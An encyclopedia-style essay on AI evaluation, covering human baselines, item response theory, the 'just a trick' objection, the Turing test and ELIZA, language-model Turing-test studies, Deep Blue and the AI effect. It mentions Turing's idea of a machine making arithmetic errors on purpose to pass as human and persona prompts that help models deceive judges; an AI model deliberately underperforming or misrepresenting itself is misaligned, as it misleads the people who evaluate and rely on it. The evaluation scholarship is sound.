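# Measuring AI against humans or task by task, and the objection that "it's just a trick"

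## Three ways to score a machine, and five meanings of "it's just a trick"

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do. Researchers use it to track progress, companies to compare products, and governments to judge risks. Most evaluations use benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Each problem is called an item, and the score summarizes how a system did across the items, usually as the percentage it got right. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other information a reader needs to interpret a score, such as the baseline, which is the reference point for comparison, and the operational context, which includes the tools and the amount of computation the evaluators allowed.

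Even a well-documented score often doesn't settle whether a machine has shown any intelligence. In *AI Evaluation* (2014), José Hernández-Orallo traces this to two old definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and John McCarthy defined it as making intelligent machines. A system can meet Minsky's definition without meeting McCarthy's, and Hernández-Orallo observes that people then frequently stop regarding the task as an AI problem. Researchers call this the "AI effect". In everyday argument, people tend to express it as "it's just a trick".

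### Against people, by task, by ability

Human-referenced evaluation scores a system by comparing its performance with that of a group of people. An early example is the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Today, evaluations of this kind usually report a benchmark score next to a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group on the same items.

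The group of people a machine is compared with matters more than headlines suggest. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how well people solve a set of visual puzzles, warns that its average describes internet workers paid at a particular rate. Paying only for correct answers, tightening the time limit or recruiting from a broader population might have given a different figure. Sometimes critics have no measured baseline, only a flattering idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, calls this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence.

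A perfectly measured baseline would still leave a problem, because an average depends on the mix of items. Suppose a system solves 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while people solve 90% and 60%. (The numbers are invented.) The comparison then comes out three different ways:

| Share of easy items | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 87% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 75% |

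Abilities are fixed in this example, so the overall result depends only on the mix of easy and hard items. If *s* is the share of easy items, the system's lead in percentage points is 5*s* − 20(1 − *s*), or 25*s* − 20, which is zero when *s* is 0.8. The system is "superhuman" above that share and "subhuman" below it, so whoever assembles the benchmark decides which label it gets, possibly without noticing. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the contradictory reporting on AI and people to this dependence on the mix of tasks, and to the choice of human sample.

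Task-by-task evaluation leaves people out of it. A system succeeds or fails at each defined task, and resemblance to a person is irrelevant. Hernández-Orallo calls this approach task-oriented, and he writes the usual average as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, M the set of items, R(π, μ) the system's result on item μ, and p(μ) the weight of that item. E stands for expected value, since the same system may give different answers on different runs. The weights p are the item mix, so the average is as sensitive to them as before. For a specific job, though, some weights are often right. If nine in ten of the scans that reach a clinic are easy, a benchmark with 90% easy scans has the right mix for that clinic. No comparable fact determines the right mix for "human-level" in general.

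Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems. For general systems, which will face tasks that nobody prepared them for, he argues for ability-oriented evaluation. He developed this argument further in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). He defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. An ability can be necessary for a task without being sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability but also much else. He treats tasks as instruments for measuring abilities, which are constructs that a theory posits and nobody observes directly.

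An ability scale grades how much of one ability an item demands, and places systems on the same line as the items. One standard way to build such a line comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Item response theory gives the probability that a test-taker solves an item as

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's proficiency, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness with which success rises around that difficulty, and c the chance of a lucky guess. With c at 0.1, a system whose proficiency exactly equals the difficulty succeeds 55% of the time, and a hopeless one 10%. In the invented example above, a scale of this kind would keep the results on easy and hard items apart, and those results stay put however many of each the benchmark contains.

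However, psychometricians normally estimate b from the results of a population of test-takers, so the scale still depends on who sat the test, and Romero and colleagues point out that a population of AI models is a very volatile reference. The alternative is to fix the levels by properties of the items themselves, for instance measuring short-term memory by how many two-digit numbers someone can hold. Annotated demand levels, which grade each item against a written rubric, extend this to reasoning and knowledge. But levels on different scales are then no longer comparable, so a number of remembered items can't be matched to a level of, say, insight into one's own thinking. Romero and colleagues would make the scales comparable again by tying each one to the share of the world's population that succeeds at each level. People would then serve as the unit of measurement, much as the horse did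 in James Watt's horsepower.

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object that Hernández-Orallo's division of labour does not fit real systems neatly. A narrow system that works in changing surroundings, among other agents, already needs fairly general abilities to do its one job, and its task score may be a poor guide to what happens when conditions shift. This seems right, and it suggests choosing the measure by the claim someone wants to make. For example, a task score can show that a system sorts these parcels, but the claim that it can find its way around needs evidence about that ability, even if the system only ever sorts parcels.

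Claims of the second sort rest on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Andrew Bean and colleagues of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, says that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. The review calls for better practice and includes a checklist. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that calling a dataset "reading comprehension" expresses its makers' hope but doesn't prove that it tests that ability.

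### The cheat and the nervous student

Performance is how well a system does on a given set of items under given conditions. Competence is what it can do under suitable conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim".

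Performance and competence don't always match. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a knowledgeable student who panics can perform badly. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers studying language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, look for good performance without competence but almost never for competence hidden by bad performance. They also redefine competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids having to decide first whether a model "knows" anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two corresponding errors. Anthropomorphism is reading human tendencies into a machine too easily, and anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is dismissing a capacity because it does not look human.

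For a language model, the equivalent of panic is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment on grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. One version of the test showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and required it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other version skipped the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Models often did better on the direct comparison, which tests whether they track grammar without also requiring them to answer questions about it.

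Unequal conditions can produce the same effect. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

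With enough ingenuity, someone could use the distinction to excuse every failure, which would make it worthless. Firestone's chimpanzee example shows how to prevent this. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but they have the wrong vocal tract for it, so the failure proves little. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even with the obstacle removed, the case for a missing competence became much stronger. Anyone who blames a machine's failure on test conditions should likewise identify the obstacle, remove it, and test the machine again.

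### Five things the objection can mean

Critics who say "it's just a trick" accept the score but dispute what it is evidence of. Often they don't go further. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, take up Scott Aaronson's term "justaism" for dismissals of the form "it's just a next-token predictor", which don't specify what capacity the system lacks. But a critic might have a more specific charge in mind, and specific charges can be tested. The division into five charges below is this reference's own. The closest earlier list is Mitchell's (2024), which gives four reasons why a benchmark result can mislead: contamination, reliance on similar training material, shortcuts, and poor test validity. We separate the charges because they call for different experiments, and one may be true of a system when another is false.

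The simplest charge is memorisation. Test items, or close copies, may have been in the system's training data (contamination), or the designers may have built the answers in. Hernández-Orallo calls the extreme case the "big switch", in which the program recognises the problem and returns the stored solution. If the system memorised the answers, its performance should collapse on new items of the same kind and difficulty. Testers can check this by writing such items after training has ended or by keeping a set secret. They also need to check the difficulty on people, since a drop could simply mean that the new items are harder. In a subtler variant, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, the model pieces an answer together from similar questions it has seen. Light rewording will not expose that, so the new items must also differ in form. Hussain and colleagues fairly object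 that critics often give no evidence of how much the model relied on memory, and seldom explain why memory should disqualify it when people also rely on memory in reasoning tests.

New test items do not expose a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers by using a feature unrelated to the ability being tested. Mitchell's example is a system that classified skin cancers from photographs and used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because rulers appeared less often in photographs of harmless growths. New photographs taken in the same way would show the same pattern. If the charge is right, the system's answers will follow the cue, so the way to test it is to remove the cue or, better, reverse it, here by putting rulers beside the harmless growths.

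Psychologists have long practice at this. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell's post about her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out answers to sums. Hans succeeded even when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out fraud. Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face, which showed that the horse was reading expressions.

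Her other case is closer to the reversed ruler. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it back down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper, apparently preferring kindness. In 2012 a second group, led by D. Scarf, noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants tended to choose the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both, they split evenly between the two characters. The first study's lead author replied that the new scenes differed in other small ways, which may have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. The same worry applies to any altered test, including tests for machines. A 2024 replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

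A different complaint is that the machine did the task by a non-human method. This may be true even if the machine has the ability. It gives no reason to expect lower scores unless the method also handles a narrower range of inputs than the human one. In that case failures should appear as the inputs get longer, rarer or stranger, which can be tested by giving a wider range of inputs to both machines and people. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any substantive difference from human strategy shows a lack of generality. They ask instead whether the strategy is robust and general. If it is, the objection shows only that the machine works differently from a human. That difference matters a good deal to scientists who, like those Firestone addresses, want to use machines as models of the human mind, but hardly at all to someone who needs the task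 done.

Sometimes the objection is that the score depends on an aid, such as a calculator, a search engine, or the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If so, the score should fall when evaluators remove the aid, and they can test this directly. Interpreting the result is harder because it depends on the original claim. A large fall refutes a claim about the model alone, but doesn't count against a claim about the model with its tools.

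The boundary of the system is partly for evaluators to decide. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer at once with a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. They think extra computation lets the model use a competence it already has, while a sceptic could say it makes up for a competence the model lacks. The evidence doesn't settle which description is right, so evaluators do best to set the boundary before the test and apply the same rule to the human baseline.

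Finally, the ability may be real but isolated. It holds up on new items, with cues reversed, over a wide range of inputs and without aids, but it comes without the other abilities that a person with it would have. Only other tasks can test this, specifically tasks that people who pass the original test can nearly always do as well. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell notes that one skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in current AI, which does excellently on some problems and surprisingly badly on others like them. Human exams depend on one skill predicting others. A medical licensing exam samples a small part of what a doctor does, and it works because candidates who can answer the questions can usually do much that the exam leaves out.

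So when the charge of isolation is correct, we can't infer a machine's other abilities from its score, but this doesn't show that the tested ability is fake. People who think it does are assuming that a real ability must come with the same other abilities, or work by the same method, as it does in people. We can call this assumption the human template. The complaint about non-human methods relies on it too, unless someone has shown that the method breaks down.

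## The imitation game: a person as the standard

In the best-known test of machine intelligence, a machine succeeds by being mistaken for a person. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In the version that later researchers made standard, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to say which is the person.

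Turing offered this game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if ordinary usage determined the meaning of "think", an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considered absurd. Typing hides the body and the voice, so the interrogator can't penalize a machine for lacking them, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After half a minute the witness answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

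Turing's criterion is a human baseline, the rate at which the interrogator goes wrong when a man plays the machine's part. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often treat this figure as his pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that it was a forecast and not part of the criterion.

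### Turing's replies to his critics

Many of Turing's contemporaries accepted that machines could do some things but insisted that they would never do others. He listed their examples under the heading "arguments from various disabilities", including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He observed that critics seldom gave reasons, and suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for any other. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

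He also answered some items individually. For example, a machine that helps to write its own programs is in some sense the subject of its own operations, and a lack of varied behaviour mostly reflects a lack of storage. But he didn't expect such answers to impress anyone. He wrote that if you describe how a machine could do X, people will think the method "really rather base". This is an early description of the AI effect, which computer chess later illustrated.

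The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a more demanding objection: he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that examiners already use oral exams to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the exam he imagined, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the sonnet's first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. Such questions test for memorisation, because a machine that merely played back a recorded sonnet would fail the first one.

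Turing was less comfortable with another objection, which he called "a very strong one". A man who tried to pass as a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Machines might likewise fail to pass as people even if they do something that deserves to be called thinking, because it is very different from what people do. Turing replied that this need not trouble us if some machine does manage to play the game well. His reply lets a pass count as evidence of thinking but leaves failure ambiguous, since a machine that fails may be unintelligent or may just think in a way that doesn't look human.

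### How ELIZA worked

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than Turing hoped if people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described a very simple program that could keep a conversation going. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who repeats the patient's remarks as questions.

In an example from Weizenbaum, a user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords listed in its script and swaps the pronouns as it goes. The keyword "you" becomes "I", so the text now reads "I are very helpful". Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. The first rule for "you" requires the words "I remind you of" and doesn't match. The second requires "I are" with anything before and after it, so it matches and gives four parts: an empty one, "I", "are", and "very helpful". Each decomposition rule has reassembly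 rules, which are templates for a reply. Here the template is "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the same pattern matches, ELIZA uses the next template so that users don't notice the repetition.

Two refinements make the replies look more perceptive. First, keywords have ranks, and "everybody" outranks "I" because people who talk about everybody usually have someone in mind. The reply to "I know everybody laughed at me" is therefore "Who in particular are you thinking of". Second, if a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier about "my" life. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the patient types only "Bullies", and ELIZA replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend the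 patient mentioned near the start. The program has only retrieved a stored sentence, but the reply reads like insight. The largest script at the time had about fifty keywords.

Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. People now call this readiness to find understanding in a program's output the "ELIZA effect". Weizenbaum thought the psychiatric setting explained much of it. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist knows about boats and has a reason for asking, so you supply the meaning yourself and credit the psychiatrist with it.

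Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules to dispel the impression that it was intelligent. He cited the saying that "to explain is to explain away". Once observers understand a program, he wrote, its magic crumbles, they think "I could have written that", and they regard it as a curio instead of as intelligent. But an explanation alone can't show that something isn't intelligent, since a complete explanation of the human brain would presumably rule out people as well. ELIZA is a curio because its rules lead to specific failures. The template copies "very helpful" without using its meaning, so "You are very Tuesday" would get "What makes you think I am very Tuesday". And since the program discards nearly everything it receives, it can't notice that a man who said he was unmarried has just mentioned his wife. Weizenbaum suggested that a better program should infer that such a man is widowed or divorced.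 He thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, which a program could lack and still keep up a conversation.

### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a program without the failures that give ELIZA away would still not have to be intelligent. He wanted to refute the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. To rule out the problem of a gullible judge, he assumed for the sake of argument that "sensible" can be defined without relying on anyone's impressions.

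Two people typing for an hour could have an enormous but finite number of conversations, because the keys and the time are both limited. Suppose a large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps the answers that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a first sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds those that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth from one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

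The machine would also pass Turing's oral exam, since the list contains sensible answers to every follow-up question. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. Some processes rule intelligence out, in his view, but no particular process is required. If Martians behaved like us but turned out to process information quite differently, he says, refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism".

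The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a table, and Block gives the sum himself. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰. Block mentions a more economical design, a branching tree that stores only one answer to each remark. If the interrogator types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, final branches.

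Block's main response is that he doesn't need to build the machine. His opponents were defining intelligence, and their definition fails if an unintelligent machine with the right behaviour is even logically possible. An opponent might add the condition that the machine must avoid this explosion in storage or search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition then mentions what goes on inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later paper by one of his critics, defends the behavioural view by arguing that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, whatever its inner processes are.

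Block seems to be right about the definition, but evaluators rarely need one. They want to know what a score is evidence of, so physical limits matter a great deal. No real machine gets through an hour of open conversation entirely by lookup, so a pass rules out a pure lookup table but not a simpler mixture of methods. Block himself suggests combining a modest set of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks, and he notes that the machine has to do only as well as people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. How far such a mixture would get depends on how long the test lasts and how hard the judges try.

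### Judges and language models

For decades no program passed under reasonable conditions, but large language models changed that. *Who are you?* summarises an early mass experiment with a two-party version, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes at a time with either a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against a model. Judges in two-party games often mistake real people for machines, so a machine's score should be compared with a human score. In one such test, GPT-4 with the best prompt convinced judges it was human 49.7% of the time, while human participants convinced them only 66% of the time.

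In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first released in 2025), Jones and Bergen went back to three players. The interrogator holds short typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then chooses which one is human. An interrogator who guessed would choose each of them 50% of the time. With a suitable prompt, three systems reached at least 50%. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a persona, as the human in 73% of games.

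To check whether the interrogators were just credulous, the researchers included ELIZA, which interrogators took for the human in about 23% of games. They had already used ELIZA this way in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). If judges recognize ELIZA as a machine but take the language model for a human, credulity can't be the whole explanation. But 23% is high for a program like ELIZA, which suggests that some votes in any such test are close to guesses.

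The models passed only with an elaborate prompt that gave them a persona. The prompt in the 2024 test, for example, told the model to be a young person who kept answers very short, didn't take the game seriously, used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes. Such instructions help a model pass without improving its reasoning, because interrogators went largely by style and social manner, and seldom by anything one would normally call intelligence.

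If a model passes the imitation game, a critic could credit the researchers' prompt rather than the model. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received and letting it write its own prompt. They also ran the games in Finnish, which they expected to be harder because Finnish is scarcer in training data than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 judges each questioned the model and another participant, with no time limit. Seventeen judges identified the model correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

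Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because the result didn't differ significantly from chance. That rule favors the machine when the sample is small. They scored judges from −1 (all wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (all right), and the average was 0.03. With 36 judges and such scattered scores, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment shows that Finnish judges weren't reliably good at the task, but it doesn't establish that they did no better than chance.

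Half of the judges began by looking at language, especially colloquial forms, which they took as a sign of a human writer. Judges scored −0.35, well below chance, in rounds where they relied on this. They scored 0.14 when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, and 0.29 when their questions drew on known weaknesses of language models. So there were detectable differences between the AI and people, but many judges relied on misleading cues.

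Models have done less well in other formats. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups and judged which of the others were human, though people still sometimes took models for human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogue, and its human judges were right about 73% of the time. Turing had kept voices out of the game so that they wouldn't help the interrogator, and that precaution still seems to matter for current speech systems.

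### What passing measures

Segersven and Henttonen treat the game as a test of whether a player can convince particular judges that they belong to a particular social world. Sociologists have used it this way between groups of people for two decades. In one such study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns. We wouldn't conclude that they were less intelligent, just as we wouldn't conclude that about the man in Turing's first game if he failed to pass as a woman.

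To pass, a model has to follow a conversation, keep its story straight and give fitting answers to questions nobody prepared it for. ELIZA can do none of this if the judge is at all persistent. But the interrogator gives a single verdict on everything the model does. GPT-4.5 knows as much arithmetic with its persona as without it, but passes only with it. A model that gives itself away by formal punctuation fails just as one that can't follow the question does.

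Researchers can learn more from the transcripts than from the verdict, which shows only that a judge picked one player over the other. When Segersven and a colleague ran the game among rock climbers, the transcripts showed that the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Verdicts can also fail to reflect progress, since a machine could overcome half the disabilities on Turing's list and still lose every game because of the other half.

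## Chess: a solved task that stopped counting as intelligence

Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, call chess perhaps the most famous planning problem in the history of AI. It attracted researchers because a computer can't easily play it well without thinking. There are far too many lines of play to examine them all, and too many positions to memorise an answer to each, so a strong player has to look ahead selectively and judge positions she has never seen. People who can do that can usually also learn new games, explain their moves and hold a conversation, so it was natural to expect the same of a machine that played well.

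In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter turned this expectation into a forecast. He speculated that some chess programs might be able to beat anyone, "but they will not be exclusively chess programs". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. This version of the human template is unusually useful because it could be proved wrong.

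### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead. It generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. Few lines reached the end of the game, so at some depth it stopped and scored the position with an evaluation function, a formula that turns features such as each side's remaining pieces and king safety into a single number. It then worked backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming each side would pick its best move.

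Suppose Deep Blue can play A or B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +3 and +1 to Deep Blue. The opponent will choose the second, so A is worth +1. If the first reply to B that the program examines leads to a position worth −2, then B is worth −2 at most, and the program can drop B without examining the other replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without changing the value of the move the program chooses.

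A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a program that examines 200 million positions a second gets through 36 billion in three minutes. Without pruning, that is enough to look between six and seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, because 35⁶ is about 1.8 billion and 35⁷ is about 64 billion. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, so the program can search almost twice as deep in the same time.

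Deep Blue searched an average of 200 million positions a second, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The machine was a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 special chess chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) puts the speed of a single chip at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the 480 chips together averaged about a fifth of the sum of their individual speeds.

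In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a match of six games.

### "Only brute force"

Many people were unimpressed by Deep Blue's victory. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World*, a 2020 journal article, attributes it mainly to brute force and suggests that Kasparov's performance was probably more impressive, because he came so close using human intuition. In *A Gamut of Games*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer (2001) compared the 200 million positions Deep Blue examined each second with Kasparov's two, and admired the human champions for holding out so long. Hofstadter objected for a different reason. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he asked in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He wanted AI to explain how people think, and Deep Blue revealed nothing about how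 Kasparov sees a chessboard.

Hofstadter was right about that, but "only brute force" leaves out the machine's evaluation function. According to the Hot Chips slides, the designers aimed to encode every evaluation term they could find in chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room for more if new weaknesses appeared. A critic could also complain that the machine had too much help from human experts, since much of its chess knowledge came from people, but that is nearly the opposite of complaining that it had too little understanding.

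The slides also call chip speed "secondary", but this doesn't really answer the critics, because Deep Blue clearly relied on examining vastly more positions than a person can. The designers' priority was to fit everything on one chip, and they could accept a slower chip because they were going to use hundreds. Hsu adds that speed remained important.

So the method was non-human, and what remains is whether it covered a narrower range of chess than the human one. For a while it did. Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, credited him with stepping back from the game to work out where Deep Blue was weak, and then steering for those weaknesses. That is good evidence of a limited method. However, the improved machine won the next year, and in the years that followed even the best players lost any realistic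 chance against the top engines, as chess programs are called. Chess is "solved" only in this loose sense, since nobody has worked out the result of perfect play. But critics could no longer point to a kind of position in which strong people reliably beat the machines, and without one the complaint about method doesn't count against the machines' skill at chess. (Addition raises the same issue for language models.)

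### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength in a way that ignores method entirely. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, uses only the results of games. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, and A expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After the game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K at 10, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains 0.9 of a point by winning and loses 9.1 by losing, so beating weak players is a slow way to climb.

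The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, or 58%, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(3.5/2.5), or about 58 rating points. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, he would have had that 58-point lead instead. The match was historic, but six games were a small sample, and later results settled the matter.

The curve is the one from item response theory with no allowance for guessing, and with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. Elo ratings also share the weakness of scales that depend on who was tested. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating that an engine earned against other engines can't be compared with a person's unless enough games connect the two groups. Where such games exist, people and engines can be rated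 on the same scale. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes Elo as a quantitative measure of the capabilities of both human experts and machines. People who dismissed Deep Blue seldom disputed its results, but they did dispute what those results showed beyond its strength at chess.

### Moved goalposts or a bad proxy?

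Chess became the standard example of the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Hofstadter's 1979 book had already popularised a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", known as Tesler's theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed, much as Weizenbaum had, that once people understand a system, they often regard it as "just computation".

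One explanation is that people are biased. They want to keep a special place for themselves, so they change the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. If Tesler's theorem were a definition, no machine could ever count as intelligent, because each task a machine mastered would stop counting as a sign of intelligence. Brooks's observation also fits this explanation if people think less of a system merely because they understand it.

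The other explanation is that people learned that chess was not a reliable proxy for general intelligence in machines, though it might still be a reasonable one in people. They had used chess as a measurable proxy because the two seemed inseparable. When Deep Blue won, anyone who had agreed with Hofstadter's forecast could either credit Deep Blue with general intelligence or give up the supposed link. The evidence strongly favored giving up the link. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't learn, and couldn't answer elementary questions such as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. All it could do was produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

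The second explanation seems better for chess, because a well-known version of the expectation was in print eighteen years before the match and the machine was a counterexample. But it's easy to slide from one explanation into the other, as Davis does in his review. He argued that the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" at a deeper level, because Kasparov won through his power of abstraction. Then he added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame that power within a chess match. The match was a weak test of that point if a human win supports it but a human loss doesn't count against it. Asking critics beforehand what result would change their minds is therefore a useful check.

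### Testing the AI effect on people

Stories about chess can't show how common the bias is. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports five studies, with 5,111 participants, that tested whether news of AI progress changes people's idea of what is essentially human. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), the researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language, doing computations and remembering things. The other ten were "distinctive", such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed this division. They rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 attributes, but the gap was small for the shared ones and large for the distinctive ones.

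In the main experiment, about 800 people read one of two articles. Half read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the rest read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human, and those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In further studies, the researchers examined whether this happened because people tend to see non-human things as human, or because participants guessed what answer the experimenters wanted. The effect persisted, and merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

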